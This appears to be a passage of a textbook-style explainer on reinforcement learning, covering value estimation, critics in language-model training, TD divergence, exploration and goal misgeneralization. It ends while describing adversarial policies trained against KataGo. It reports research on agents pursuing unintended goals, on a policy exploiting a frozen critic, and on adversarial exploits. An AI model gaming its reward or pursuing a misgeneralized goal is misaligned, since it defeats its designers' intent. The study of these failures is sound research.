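A long sequence of small choices can be as hard to search as a single choice among a huge number of options. For example, a combination lock that takes one of 10 digits at each of 10 steps has $10^{10}$ possible sequences. If the only reward is 1 for the single sequence that opens the lock, an agent that enters digits at random needs $10^{10}$ attempts on average, which would take more than 300 years at one attempt per second.

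How many samples a better method can save depends on what the agent observes during each attempt. Suppose the lock jams visibly at the first wrong digit. A table then needs only 11 states, ten positions and "jammed", with 10 actions each. With a simulator, the agent can start at the last position, find the final digit in at most 10 tries and work backwards, using at most 100 samples in total. Without a simulator, it can remember which digits jammed the lock and open it in at most 91 attempts. Q-learning that starts from estimates of 0 and breaks ties at random can't distinguish those digits from the correct ones until it first opens the lock, because every estimate stays at 0. Until then it searches at random, unless the designer adds a bonus for trying new actions.

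If the lock gives no feedback until the tenth digit, every partial sequence is a separate state, so the table has about 1.1 billion states and 11 billion entries. A simulator doesn't help, because the start of the right combination looks like the start of any other. The best method is to try combinations without repeats, which takes 5 billion attempts on average.

### Similar actions and shared features

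The sample counts above apply when knowing the value of one action gives no information about the value of another. In most real tasks, a learner can infer something about one action's value from another's. For example, a viewer who enjoys one detective film will probably enjoy a similar one. A learner that can use such similarities needs far less data.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used prior information about actions to build an action embedding, which represents each action as a point in a continuous space and places similar actions close together. The policy outputs a point in this space, a search finds the nearest real actions, and the critic chooses among them. Approximate search takes time proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions, which made training practical on tasks with up to a million actions.

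An agent can also learn the embedding. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) describes a method that collects up to 600,000 transitions by acting at random, then trains a model to predict which action led from one state to the next. Actions with similar effects get similar embeddings. This works well if actions with similar effects also have similar values. It would fail on the combination lock, because digits close to the right one are no more valuable than other wrong digits.

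Another approach is to evaluate only a random sample of the actions. A sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including one of the best 1 percent, whether there are ten thousand actions or ten billion. Sampling also reduces maximisation bias. Under the same noise, the largest of 100 estimates is 2.5 too high on average, compared with 4.9 for the largest of a million. But an action in the best 1 percent may still have little value. If only one action in a million is good, a sample of 300 will miss it 99.97 percent of the time. A policy that proposes promising candidates does better than random sampling, but only where it has already learned something about which actions are good.

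Linear MDPs make the idea of shared structure exact. Each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its features $\varphi(s,a)$, and both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$R(s,a) = \varphi(s,a)\cdot\theta, \qquad p(s' \mid s,a) = \varphi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s')$$

In the simplest case, every action is a known blend of $d$ basic actions, and the agent only has to learn what the basic ones do. Substituting both expressions into the Bellman equation gives

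$$Q(s,a) = \varphi(s,a)\cdot\Big[\theta + \gamma\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The bracket doesn't depend on the state or the action, so one Bellman update produces action values that are linear in the features, even if the agent's current values for the next states are wrong. The agent can therefore fit $d$ numbers instead of $SA$, and some algorithms need an amount of data that grows only polynomially with $d$ and the horizon, however many actions there are.

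### When the optimal values are linear and learning is still hard

Linear MDPs restrict the whole environment. A weaker assumption is that the optimal action values are linear in known features, so that $Q^*(s,a) = \varphi(s,a)\cdot w$ for some unknown $w$. An agent that could observe the optimal values of $d$ actions with linearly independent features could solve for the $d$ entries of $w$. But the agent observes only rewards and next states. To sample an action's optimal value, it would have to act optimally afterwards, which it hasn't yet learned to do.

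*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), by Gellért Weisz and colleagues, proves that under the weaker assumption, even with a simulator, any method that reliably finds a good policy in all such environments needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features or the length of the task, whichever is smaller. The proof uses a family of environments, each with its own secret action. Missing that action at the start lowers the return by at least 0.25, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the samples contain almost no information about which action it is.

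Even when values are linear, an action can be hard to find because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. With 1,000 features, a standard probability argument shows that there are more than six million directions such that the cosine of the angle between any two is below 1/4. If each action has its own direction, knowing the values of many actions gives little information about the rest.

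That proof requires exponentially many actions, so it left open whether the problem would be easy with fewer. In 2021 Weisz, Csaba Szepesvári and András György showed that an exponential lower bound holds even when the number of actions grows like the smaller of $d^{1/4}$ and the square root of the task's length, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10,000 features and a task of 100 steps, both are 10, up to constant factors. If the number of actions is small and fixed, and the optimal state values are linear in known features, a planning algorithm called TensorPlan needs only polynomially many samples, although the exponent rises with the number of actions.

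These worst-case results show that good features for the optimal values can't guarantee efficient learning without further assumptions about the environment. A neural network may still succeed on a particular task.

### Critics for language models

A developer training a language model can treat each token as an action or the whole answer as one action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so neither a table of their values nor a random search is feasible. Training works because the model has already learned from existing text to give almost all of these answers a negligible probability, though this also limits the range of answers it generates.

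The critic predicts only the results of the current policy, so its target contains no maximum over tokens and it avoids the bias that slows Q-learning. The bias returns if a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest estimated value, because that estimate tends to be too high.

A partial answer is only text, so a developer can have the model continue it as many times as needed. This provides the kind of simulator that the theory assumes. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this method to test PPO's critic on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. They took the average result of 256 continuations as the true value of each partial solution. At its best, the critic came within 0.05 of that value for 65 percent of partial solutions, while the average of nine new continuations came that close for 70 to 90 percent. The critic still looked well trained by the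 usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the returns.

The comparison makes the nine-continuation averages look somewhat more accurate than they are. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. Their high score must come mainly from partial solutions that almost always succeed or almost always fail. Still, the critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the outcome should be easiest to predict. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggested that early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied, so a critic that relies on memory does worse on the later steps.

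Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common form of the group comparison that replaced the critic. It scores each answer in a group, often of 16, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same score, regardless of its importance. According to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), GRPO is attractive because PPO typically keeps four models in memory (the policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy and a reward model), and the critic is a known source of instability and bias.

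Such coarse scores work better on long answers than classical theory suggests they should. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) proposes that this is because the computation that updates the policy already carries a signal similar to the gradient of a value function, even without a critic. The derivation treats text generation as continuous and differentiable, whereas tokens are discrete, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

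Other researchers have repaired the critic. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so with a sound method it should master them almost completely. Training with the standard recipe collapsed. They traced the instability to several design choices, including a critic that could predict values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was 0 or 1, and training targets that included the critic's own earlier estimates. The critic matched those targets almost perfectly while the policy's training remained unstable, so the usual accuracy measure did not reveal the problem. They confined the critic's estimates to the possible range and trained it on final rewards alone.

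They then compared the repaired critic, using one answer per question, with a group method using 16 answers per question, keeping the total number of answers the same. The critic did better on a set of about 40,000 problems. It also did better with one version of a 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well with another. The comparison leaves out the computation the critic requires. Showing the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees, improved results further in mathematics. In a task where a second model graded answers against a rubric, showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but didn't improve the policy.

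Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, asked when a critic is worth having, using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Each training update moves the policy in a direction calculated from a batch of $B$ attempts. They measured how well this direction agrees with the ideal one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and approximated the expected agreement by

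$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the agreement that an unlimited batch would reach, and $\nu$ measures the noise. A critic usually lowers the noise but also lowers $c$, because its errors don't average out. If, for example, $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ with a critic, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ without one, then a batch of 16 attempts gives an agreement of 0.30 with the critic and 0.13 without it. The two methods are equal at 1,500 attempts, and at 4,096 the agreement is 0.79 with the critic and 0.90 without it.

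The training runs broadly followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version with a critic scored 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points higher than GRPO with batches of 4 and 16 answers, while GRPO matched or beat every version with a critic at 1,024 and 4,096. Wei and colleagues also trained agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal over as many as 64 turns. In these tasks, versions with a critic scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO at batches of 128 and 512. One of them reached the same result at a batch of 128 as GRPO did at 512, using 91 hours of processor time instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO matched the versions with a critic using 18 to 29 percent less computation. The terminal results are less certain than the mathematics results because they come from one training run per setting instead of three.

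Wei and colleagues could measure the noise directly in simulated control tasks, and on one task it rose from 144 to 4,032 as the number of steps increased from 5 to 200. Critics may therefore become more useful as language models take on longer tasks, particularly where each attempt is expensive. Sometimes a critic is the only option. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some environments allow only one attempt at each task, so there are no other attempts to compare it with.

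*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematical problems, freezes the critic, calibrates its estimates and continues to train the policy with those estimates as the only reward. According to the paper, a well-pretrained critic is accurate enough for this over the later part of an answer, where Kazemnejad and colleagues had found their critic least accurate. Because the critic is frozen and there is no other reward, the continued training doesn't correct the critic's mistakes, and the policy learns to produce whatever text the critic rates highly.

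## Estimating values for situations never visited

When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, the entry for a state it has never visited still holds its initial estimate. For an agent that sees its environment through a camera, this applies to nearly every state. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible versions, about $10^{120}$, so the agent will almost never see exactly the same image twice. It has to estimate the value of a new image from the values of similar images it has already seen.

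Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest case the formula is linear, $V_w(s) = w\cdot\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi(s)$ is a list of features of the state. A neural network is a nonlinear formula, often with millions or billions of weights. TD learning then adjusts the weights instead of a table entry:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)\,\big]\,\nabla_w V_w(s)$$

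The last factor, the gradient, measures how strongly each weight affects the estimate for $s$. In a linear formula, it is $\varphi(s)$. An update at one state also changes the estimates of all states with overlapping features, including states the agent has never seen.

### The closest fit

A formula with fewer weights than there are states usually can't reproduce every true value. For example, the coin-flipping robot's values of 0.429, 0.524 and 0.736 don't lie on a straight line, so the robot can't match all three if it estimates them with the formula $a + bx$, where $x$ is 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. If the robot starts every run at A, it spends on average half its time at A, a third at B and a sixth at C.

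| Position | Share of visits | True value | Closest line | Limit of TD learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.424 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.524 | 0.559 | 0.560 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.736 | 0.701 | 0.696 |
| Typical error | | | 0.0260 | 0.0266 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, with each position weighted by its share of visits. TD learning ends up slightly further from the true values than the closest line because its targets contain its own imperfect estimates.

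Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with a linear formula converges with probability 1 if the agent follows one fixed policy and updates each state as it passes through. The agent must keep returning to every state, no feature may be a combination of the others, and the learning rates must satisfy the same two requirements as in the Q-learning theorem. They also limited how bad the result can be. Write $\hat V$ for the limit, $\Pi V$ for the closest function to $V$ that the formula can express, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the typical error. Then

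$$\lVert \hat V - V_\pi \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \Pi V_\pi - V_\pi \rVert$$

The proof resembles the one for value iteration. At the limit, applying a Bellman update to $\hat V$ and then taking the closest expressible function gives $\hat V$ again. Applying the same two steps to the true values gives $\Pi V_\pi$, since the update leaves true values unchanged. The two steps together shrink distances by a factor of at least $\gamma$, so $\hat V$ is no further from $\Pi V_\pi$ than $\gamma$ times its distance from $V_\pi$. Going from $\hat V$ to $V_\pi$ by way of $\Pi V_\pi$ therefore gives

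$$\lVert \hat V - V_\pi \rVert \;\le\; \gamma\,\lVert \hat V - V_\pi \rVert + \lVert \Pi V_\pi - V_\pi \rVert$$

and rearranging gives the bound. If the formula can express the true values exactly, the right-hand side is zero and TD learning finds them. Otherwise the error can be up to 10 times the smallest possible one for $\gamma = 0.9$, and up to 100 times for $\gamma = 0.99$. These factors are pessimistic. The two parts of the error are at right angles to each other, so Pythagoras's theorem reduces the factor to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is 2.3 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 7.1 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

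The agent can also rely less on its own estimates. A parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the targets give to rewards the agent actually receives further along its path. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter version of the work, gives the general factor as $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. This factor falls to 1 when $\lambda = 1$, so an agent that learns from complete returns reaches the closest fit. They add that agents have often learned faster in experiments with a smaller $\lambda$.

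All of these bounds weight each state's error by how often the agent visits it. If the typical error is 0.1, the estimate for a state that accounts for one visit in a million could be off by 100. A state the agent never visits has no weight, so the bounds don't limit its error. In the corridor, the line fitted by TD learning assigns 0.29 to a position behind the wall at A. The robot has never been there, and it could find a second dock or a staircase.

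### How the estimates can diverge

The theorem requires the agent to update states as often as its policy visits them. On average, the next states then occur with the same frequencies as the current ones, so averaging over next states can't increase the typical error. This argument can fail with other frequencies. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for every other set of frequencies, TD learning diverges for some environment and choice of features.

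Two states are enough to show how. The first has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, so their estimates are $w$ and $2w$. The first leads to the second, the second leads back to the first, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, which the formula can express exactly with $w = 0$. Suppose the agent only makes updates from the first state. The prediction error is $0 + \gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma-1)w$, so each update gives

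$$w \leftarrow \big[1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight grows by 8 percent per update and about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. Each update raises the first estimate towards the second, but the shared weight raises the second estimate twice as much, so the gap between the first estimate and its target widens. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

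An update from the second state would correct this. The prediction error there is $0.9w - 2w = -1.1w$, and with a feature of 2 the update shrinks the weight by 22 percent. An agent that follows the policy alternates between the two states, so each pair of updates reduces the weight by about 16 percent. The weight shrinks even if only one update in four comes from the second state.

The divergence in this example depends on three conditions, which researchers call the deadly triad. The first is function approximation. With a table, the second state's estimate would stay fixed and the first would settle at 0.9 times that number, which may be wrong but is finite. The second is learning from one's own estimates. If the agent used complete returns as targets, every target would be 0 and the weight would shrink by 10 percent per update. The third is off-policy data, in which transitions occur at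 different frequencies than they would under the policy whose values the agent is learning. Q-learning always involves some off-policy data because it explores while estimating the values of a policy that doesn't.

Leemon Baird's better-known 1995 example has seven states and eight weights. As Murphy explains, all its rewards are 0 and its formula can express the true values exactly, yet the weights grow without limit when the agent learns about one policy while following another. With a nonlinear formula, TD learning can diverge even when the agent learns about the same policy it follows. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed such a formula, but they called it "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way.

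### Ways to prevent divergence

DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, popularised a simple remedy: computing targets with a frozen copy of the network, called a target network, and refreshing the copy from time to time. In the two-state example, a frozen copy with weight $\bar w$ gives a fixed target of $1.8\bar w$, and the agent's weight settles there until the next refresh. If the agent refreshes the copy every 100 updates, the weight grows 1.8-fold over those updates instead of 2,200-fold. But it still keeps growing, reaching about 2,100 times its original value after 13 refreshes. Murphy describes target networks as a heuristic.

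Gradient TD methods address the cause more directly by starting with an objective to minimise. Ordinary TD updates don't follow the gradient of any objective, so no quantity is guaranteed to decrease as learning proceeds. The first gradient TD method, published in 2008, minimised the squared length of the average TD update. In the two-state example, the average update is proportional to $0.8w$, so the objective is $0.64w^2$, and following its gradient shrinks the weight by 6.4 percent per step. In general, the gradient is a product of two averages, which a single transition can't estimate without bias, so the algorithm uses a second set of weights to track one of the averages.

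With linear formulas, these methods converge on off-policy data under conditions much like those for ordinary TD learning, but they may converge to the wrong values. Suppose both states now give a reward of 1 at every step, so both true values are 10, and the agent still updates only from the first state. The average update is zero when $1 + 1.8w - w = 0$, which gives $w = -1.25$. The agent therefore values the states at −1.25 and −2.5, although it has never received a negative reward and its prediction error at the first state is zero. If it updated from both states equally often, TD learning would give 2.1 and 4.3, while the closest fit to the true values would be 6 and 12.

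A more recent remedy also covers neural networks. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, studied layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a standard operation that rescales the outputs of a network layer to a common size. Suppose a small change in the final layer's weights alters the estimate for the current state by $a$ and the estimate for the next state by $b$. TD learning tends to undo the change if $\gamma ab - a^2$ is negative on average, and tends to amplify it if that average is positive. In the two-state example $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, which gives 0.8, the growth rate found above. Completing the square shows how large the expression can become:

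$$\gamma ab - a^2 \;=\; \frac{\gamma^2 b^2}{4} - \Big(a - \frac{\gamma b}{2}\Big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2 b^2}{4}$$

Without normalisation, $b$ can be arbitrarily large. LayerNorm limits the features entering the final layer to a length of 1, so $b$ can't exceed the size of the weight change. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the simplest form of network, the amplification is at most about 0.2, and a mild penalty on large final-layer weights is enough to cancel it. The network's nonlinearity causes a separate instability, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

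Gallici and colleagues proved that with LayerNorm and such a penalty, TD learning converges for every sufficiently wide network, even on off-policy data and without a target network. The theorem assumes the weights stay within a bounded region and the data come from a fixed distribution, whereas a learning agent changes its data whenever it changes its behavior. They also point out that the value error may not be zero when the average update is zero. A strong penalty would also pull the estimates towards zero.

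In one study, LayerNorm with a small penalty stabilised learning on Baird's example, and most of the effect came from LayerNorm. In the same study, a version of Q-learning without a target network or a large store of past experience reached human-level scores in 40 of 57 Atari games. It fell short mainly in games where rewards are hard to find. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that LayerNorm in the critic made training faster and more stable for simulated robots that learned from fixed datasets. Adding it only to the policy network made results worse on one of the two robots. These tests used three training runs per setting.

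LayerNorm also limits how large estimates can get away from the data. This matters because Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, which may be an untried action whose estimate no reward has corrected. Murphy reproduces an illustration in which two networks learn from points in a circle of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. Outside the circle, LayerNorm keeps the estimates bounded and prevents extreme overestimates. But the true distance grows without limit, so bounded estimates must be wrong far enough from the circle.

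### Values that the data leave open

Even if training is stable and every prediction error is zero, value estimates can be wrong wherever the agent has no data. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for environments without randomness and with a known reward function. It considers an agent that has a set of recorded transitions and a list of possible environments, each with its own optimal action values. The agent can keep every value function on the list that satisfies the Bellman equation for those transitions, or it can first discard the environments that contradict the transitions and keep only the value functions of the rest. The second method never leaves more candidates than the first and sometimes leaves fewer. If the list contains every possible table of transitions, both methods leave the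 same candidates.

One experiment compared a DQN agent trained directly on recorded moves with agents that first learned to predict the effects of moves. The mazes were three by three cells, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reached the goal. The training data covered every move in every single-wall maze, but only the moves along the path to the goal in certain two-wall mazes. In one cell of a two-wall maze, the only recorded move was to the right, which was correct there, but in the single-wall mazes moving right from that cell was always worse than moving up. The researchers predicted that this conflict would make the DQN agent fail on those two-wall mazes, and it did. The other agents succeeded because they had learned from the single-wall mazes how walls block movement. When the training data included no two-wall mazes, every agent failed.

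Even with unlimited data, it can remain ambiguous which features of a situation produce the reward. Suppose an agent in a video game receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, and the coin always lies next to a wall. A linear critic has one feature for each object. The wall covers more of the screen, so its feature is 3 when present and the coin's is 1. Every update then changes the wall's weight three times as much as the coin's. Starting from zero, the weights settle at 3 for the wall and 1 for the coin, since $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$. The critic's estimate is now correct whenever the two appear together, so more levels of this type won't change its weights. But it would estimate a coin alone at 1 and a wall alone at 9, when the correct values are 10 and 0.

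If the coin were away from the wall in a few levels, only a weight of 10 for the coin and 0 for the wall would fit all the data. In the limit, any nonzero share of such levels would be enough, although a small share would make learning slower.

### The CoinRun experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a similar situation with neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the coin always at the right end next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

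This failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward from its training. It differs from a mistake in the reward function, since the reward for the coin was what the designers intended. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the failure became much less common, and more random placement reduced it further.

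They also examined the critic separately from the policy. On 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Byrnes had warned in 2021 that a value function takes different inputs from the reward function. In CoinRun, the game's code checks whether the agent has reached the coin, while the critic receives only the screen image and can predict the same reward from the wall at the end of the level.

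The policy did not follow the critic's estimates. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent pursuing high estimates would have stopped there or turned back. PPO uses the critic to train the policy but not to choose actions, so nothing forces the two to agree in unfamiliar situations. Langosco and colleagues note that the policy could therefore misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true values.

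Other environments produced similar failures. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Either choice was consistent with the rewards it had received, because color and shape had never varied separately in training.

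In a fourth experiment, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key increased the expected return, and an accurate value function would have included that. But the agent learned to value keys in themselves. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

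In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and confirmed the result. They also found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level could find coins anywhere. A modest amount of variation isn't always enough, however. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

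Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that the coin had little effect on a standard agent in *CoinRun*. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it by accident in 55.50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. Langosco and colleagues had also found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, though they calculated that baseline differently.

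Armstrong and colleagues then let an agent collect images from 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards. Their algorithm compared these with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for reaching the coin. A person can choose between the two by looking at one example image for each. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, a clear improvement. The person's choice supplied information that the training rewards couldn't provide. Without that choice, an agent trained on the average of the two candidates collected the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. A company that employed two of the researchers owns the algorithm.

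## Incomplete exploration

The CoinRun agents could not have found a coin away from the wall during training, because the designers never put one there. In most environments, the evidence that would correct an agent's estimates is available, but an agent that acts on those estimates may never take the action that would reveal it. The agent that always stayed in state A is an example.

### A better option abandoned

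Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.6. The agent tries each option once, estimates each option's value as its average payoff so far, and then always takes the option with the higher estimate. With probability 0.4, the first risky trial pays 0. The agent then takes the safe option forever, and its estimate for the better option stays at 0.

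Even if the first trial pays 1, the agent may still abandon the risky option. It continues with that option until failures outnumber successes, when the average drops below 0.5. Starting from one success, the probability that this ever happens is $(0.4/0.6)^2 = 4/9$. In total, the agent abandons the better option with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4/9 = 2/3$.

In both cases the final estimate is too low. If it were too high, the agent would keep choosing the risky option and the results would bring the estimate down.

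### Rational learners that stop

A more careful agent would consider what it could learn from another trial. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who maximises expected discounted profit, choosing from a finite set of prices, is generally not certain to learn the truth eventually.

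The two options show why. Suppose the agent knows that the risky option pays 1 with probability either 0.6 or 0.2, and at first considers both equally likely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the safe option for ever is worth 5. Trying the risky option once and acting as well as possible afterwards is worth slightly more, at least 5.02, so the agent tries it. If the trial pays 0, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of the better version to

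$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A second trial would now be worth at most 4.98, so the agent stops for good. If the option is the better version, this happens with probability 0.4, just as it does to the greedy agent. The rational agent knows it may be wrong, but it expects to lose more reward by finding out than it would gain. A more patient agent is less likely to make this mistake, but it still can. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent is certain to stop if its first six trials all fail, which has a probability of about 0.4 percent.

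A learner can also get stuck while its predictions are accurate. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the probability of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price cannot show which is correct. A seller who always maximises the expected profit from the next customer will charge exactly 1 if it assigns the second formula a probability of 2/3. Its belief then never changes, so it keeps charging 1, although the best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second.

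Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller learns the correct formula exponentially fast if it avoids prices at which the two formulas make nearly equal predictions. Two modified versions of the short-sighted policy lose only a bounded amount of profit in total, compared with a seller who knows the demand from the start. In this problem, a little deliberate experimentation sacrifices little profit, but the seller must know which prices are informative.

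### Methods of exploration

The simplest remedy is to choose a random action from time to time. If the agent with two options does this on a tenth of its steps, it takes the neglected option once every 20 steps on average, and its estimate for that option approaches 0.6. In an environment with a finite table, where the agent can always return to every state, random actions provide the infinitely many trials that the Q-learning theorem requires.

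As with the combination lock, random actions rarely reach a reward at the end of a long path, and misleading estimates make this worse. Suppose the path takes ten moves, with two actions at each step, and the agent's estimates always favour the wrong action, so that it picks the right one with probability 0.05. The probability of ten correct moves in a row is then $0.05^{10}$, or about one in $10^{13}$, compared with about one in 1,000 for an agent that always moves at random.

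Another method adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. A common rule for choosing between options with payoffs from 0 to 1 is to take the one with the highest value of

$$\text{average payoff} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of choices so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that option. The bonus for a neglected option keeps growing until the agent returns to it. After an unlucky first trial, the agent in the example takes the safe option twice more and then tries the risky one again. The standard proof limits the average number of inferior choices to about $8\ln t/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value. With a difference of 0.1, that is about 11,000 in the first million choices, compared with 50,000 for an agent that has found the better option but still acts randomly a tenth of the time.

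Bonuses also help on long paths, because the Bellman equation carries them back to earlier states, so the agent can plan a route to something it has hardly tried. Some algorithms that use bonuses act almost optimally on all but a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. This limit is useless when nearly every camera image is new. Nearly every visit count is then 0 or 1, so the bonuses no longer distinguish a new room from a familiar one in slightly different light. Developers therefore estimate how similar a situation is to earlier ones. The guarantee then depends on the similarity measure, and if that measure treats an important difference as trivial, the bonus disappears before the agent has tested the difference.

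In posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's value, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. If the agent starts by treating every success probability as equally likely, then after one failure the risky option's draw has a 25 percent chance of exceeding 0.5. That chance stays the same until the agent tries the option again, so it will eventually do so, after four steps on average. In simple problems like this one, the number of inferior choices again grows only logarithmically.

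In an MDP, the agent can draw a complete set of transition probabilities and rewards from its posterior distribution, then follow the best policy for them for a while. This lets it carry out a long sequence of unfamiliar moves, which independent random actions almost never produce. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for neural networks, so developers approximate it, for example by training ten networks on different samples of the data and picking one at random. If all ten wrongly estimate that an action is worthless, the agent has no reason to try it.

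Curiosity methods reward the agent for surprise, usually measured by its error in predicting what happens next. They need no counts and can lead an agent through environments with few other rewards. But they have no general guarantee, because some things stay unpredictable however long the agent studies them. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner sees a screen at A that shows a random digit at every step, and the robot gets a bonus of 0.1 for each wrong prediction. It will be wrong nine times out of ten on average, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ watching forever is worth $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$. Docking from A is worth only 0.81, so even a robot with perfectly accurate value estimates for reward plus bonus would keep watching the screen and never charge.

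### Exploration by choice

People explore large environments by playing, designing experiments and working backwards from what they want to achieve. Chemists, for example, don't mix substances at random. A highly capable agent would presumably explore similarly, using its world model to predict which experiments would be informative and its values to decide which are worth running. Some experiments would destroy the agent, so it would have good reason to avoid them.

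Turner's argument against applying the convergence theorems to such agents depends on this point. If an agent chooses its experiments by their expected value, its current estimates influence which estimates it will later correct. An agent that starts out valuing one kind of activity collects detailed evidence about it and little about the alternatives. Two agents with the same reward function and learning rule could therefore end up with different values if their early experiences differ.

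However, the same abilities can also widen exploration. An agent that plans can reach situations that random actions would almost never produce, including ones its designers hoped it would avoid. It can also test an option it currently rates low if the result would be useful enough. So when an agent explores deliberately, the outcome depends on its values and on how much it values information, but it won't necessarily explore less.

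### Blind spots in Go programs

Go programs show how large the remaining errors can be. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search uses both to examine possible continuations. Because KataGo plays both sides, its own moves determine which positions it learns about.

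*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The opponents could query KataGo's network but could not see its weights. The first successful opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers then blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a second opponent with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

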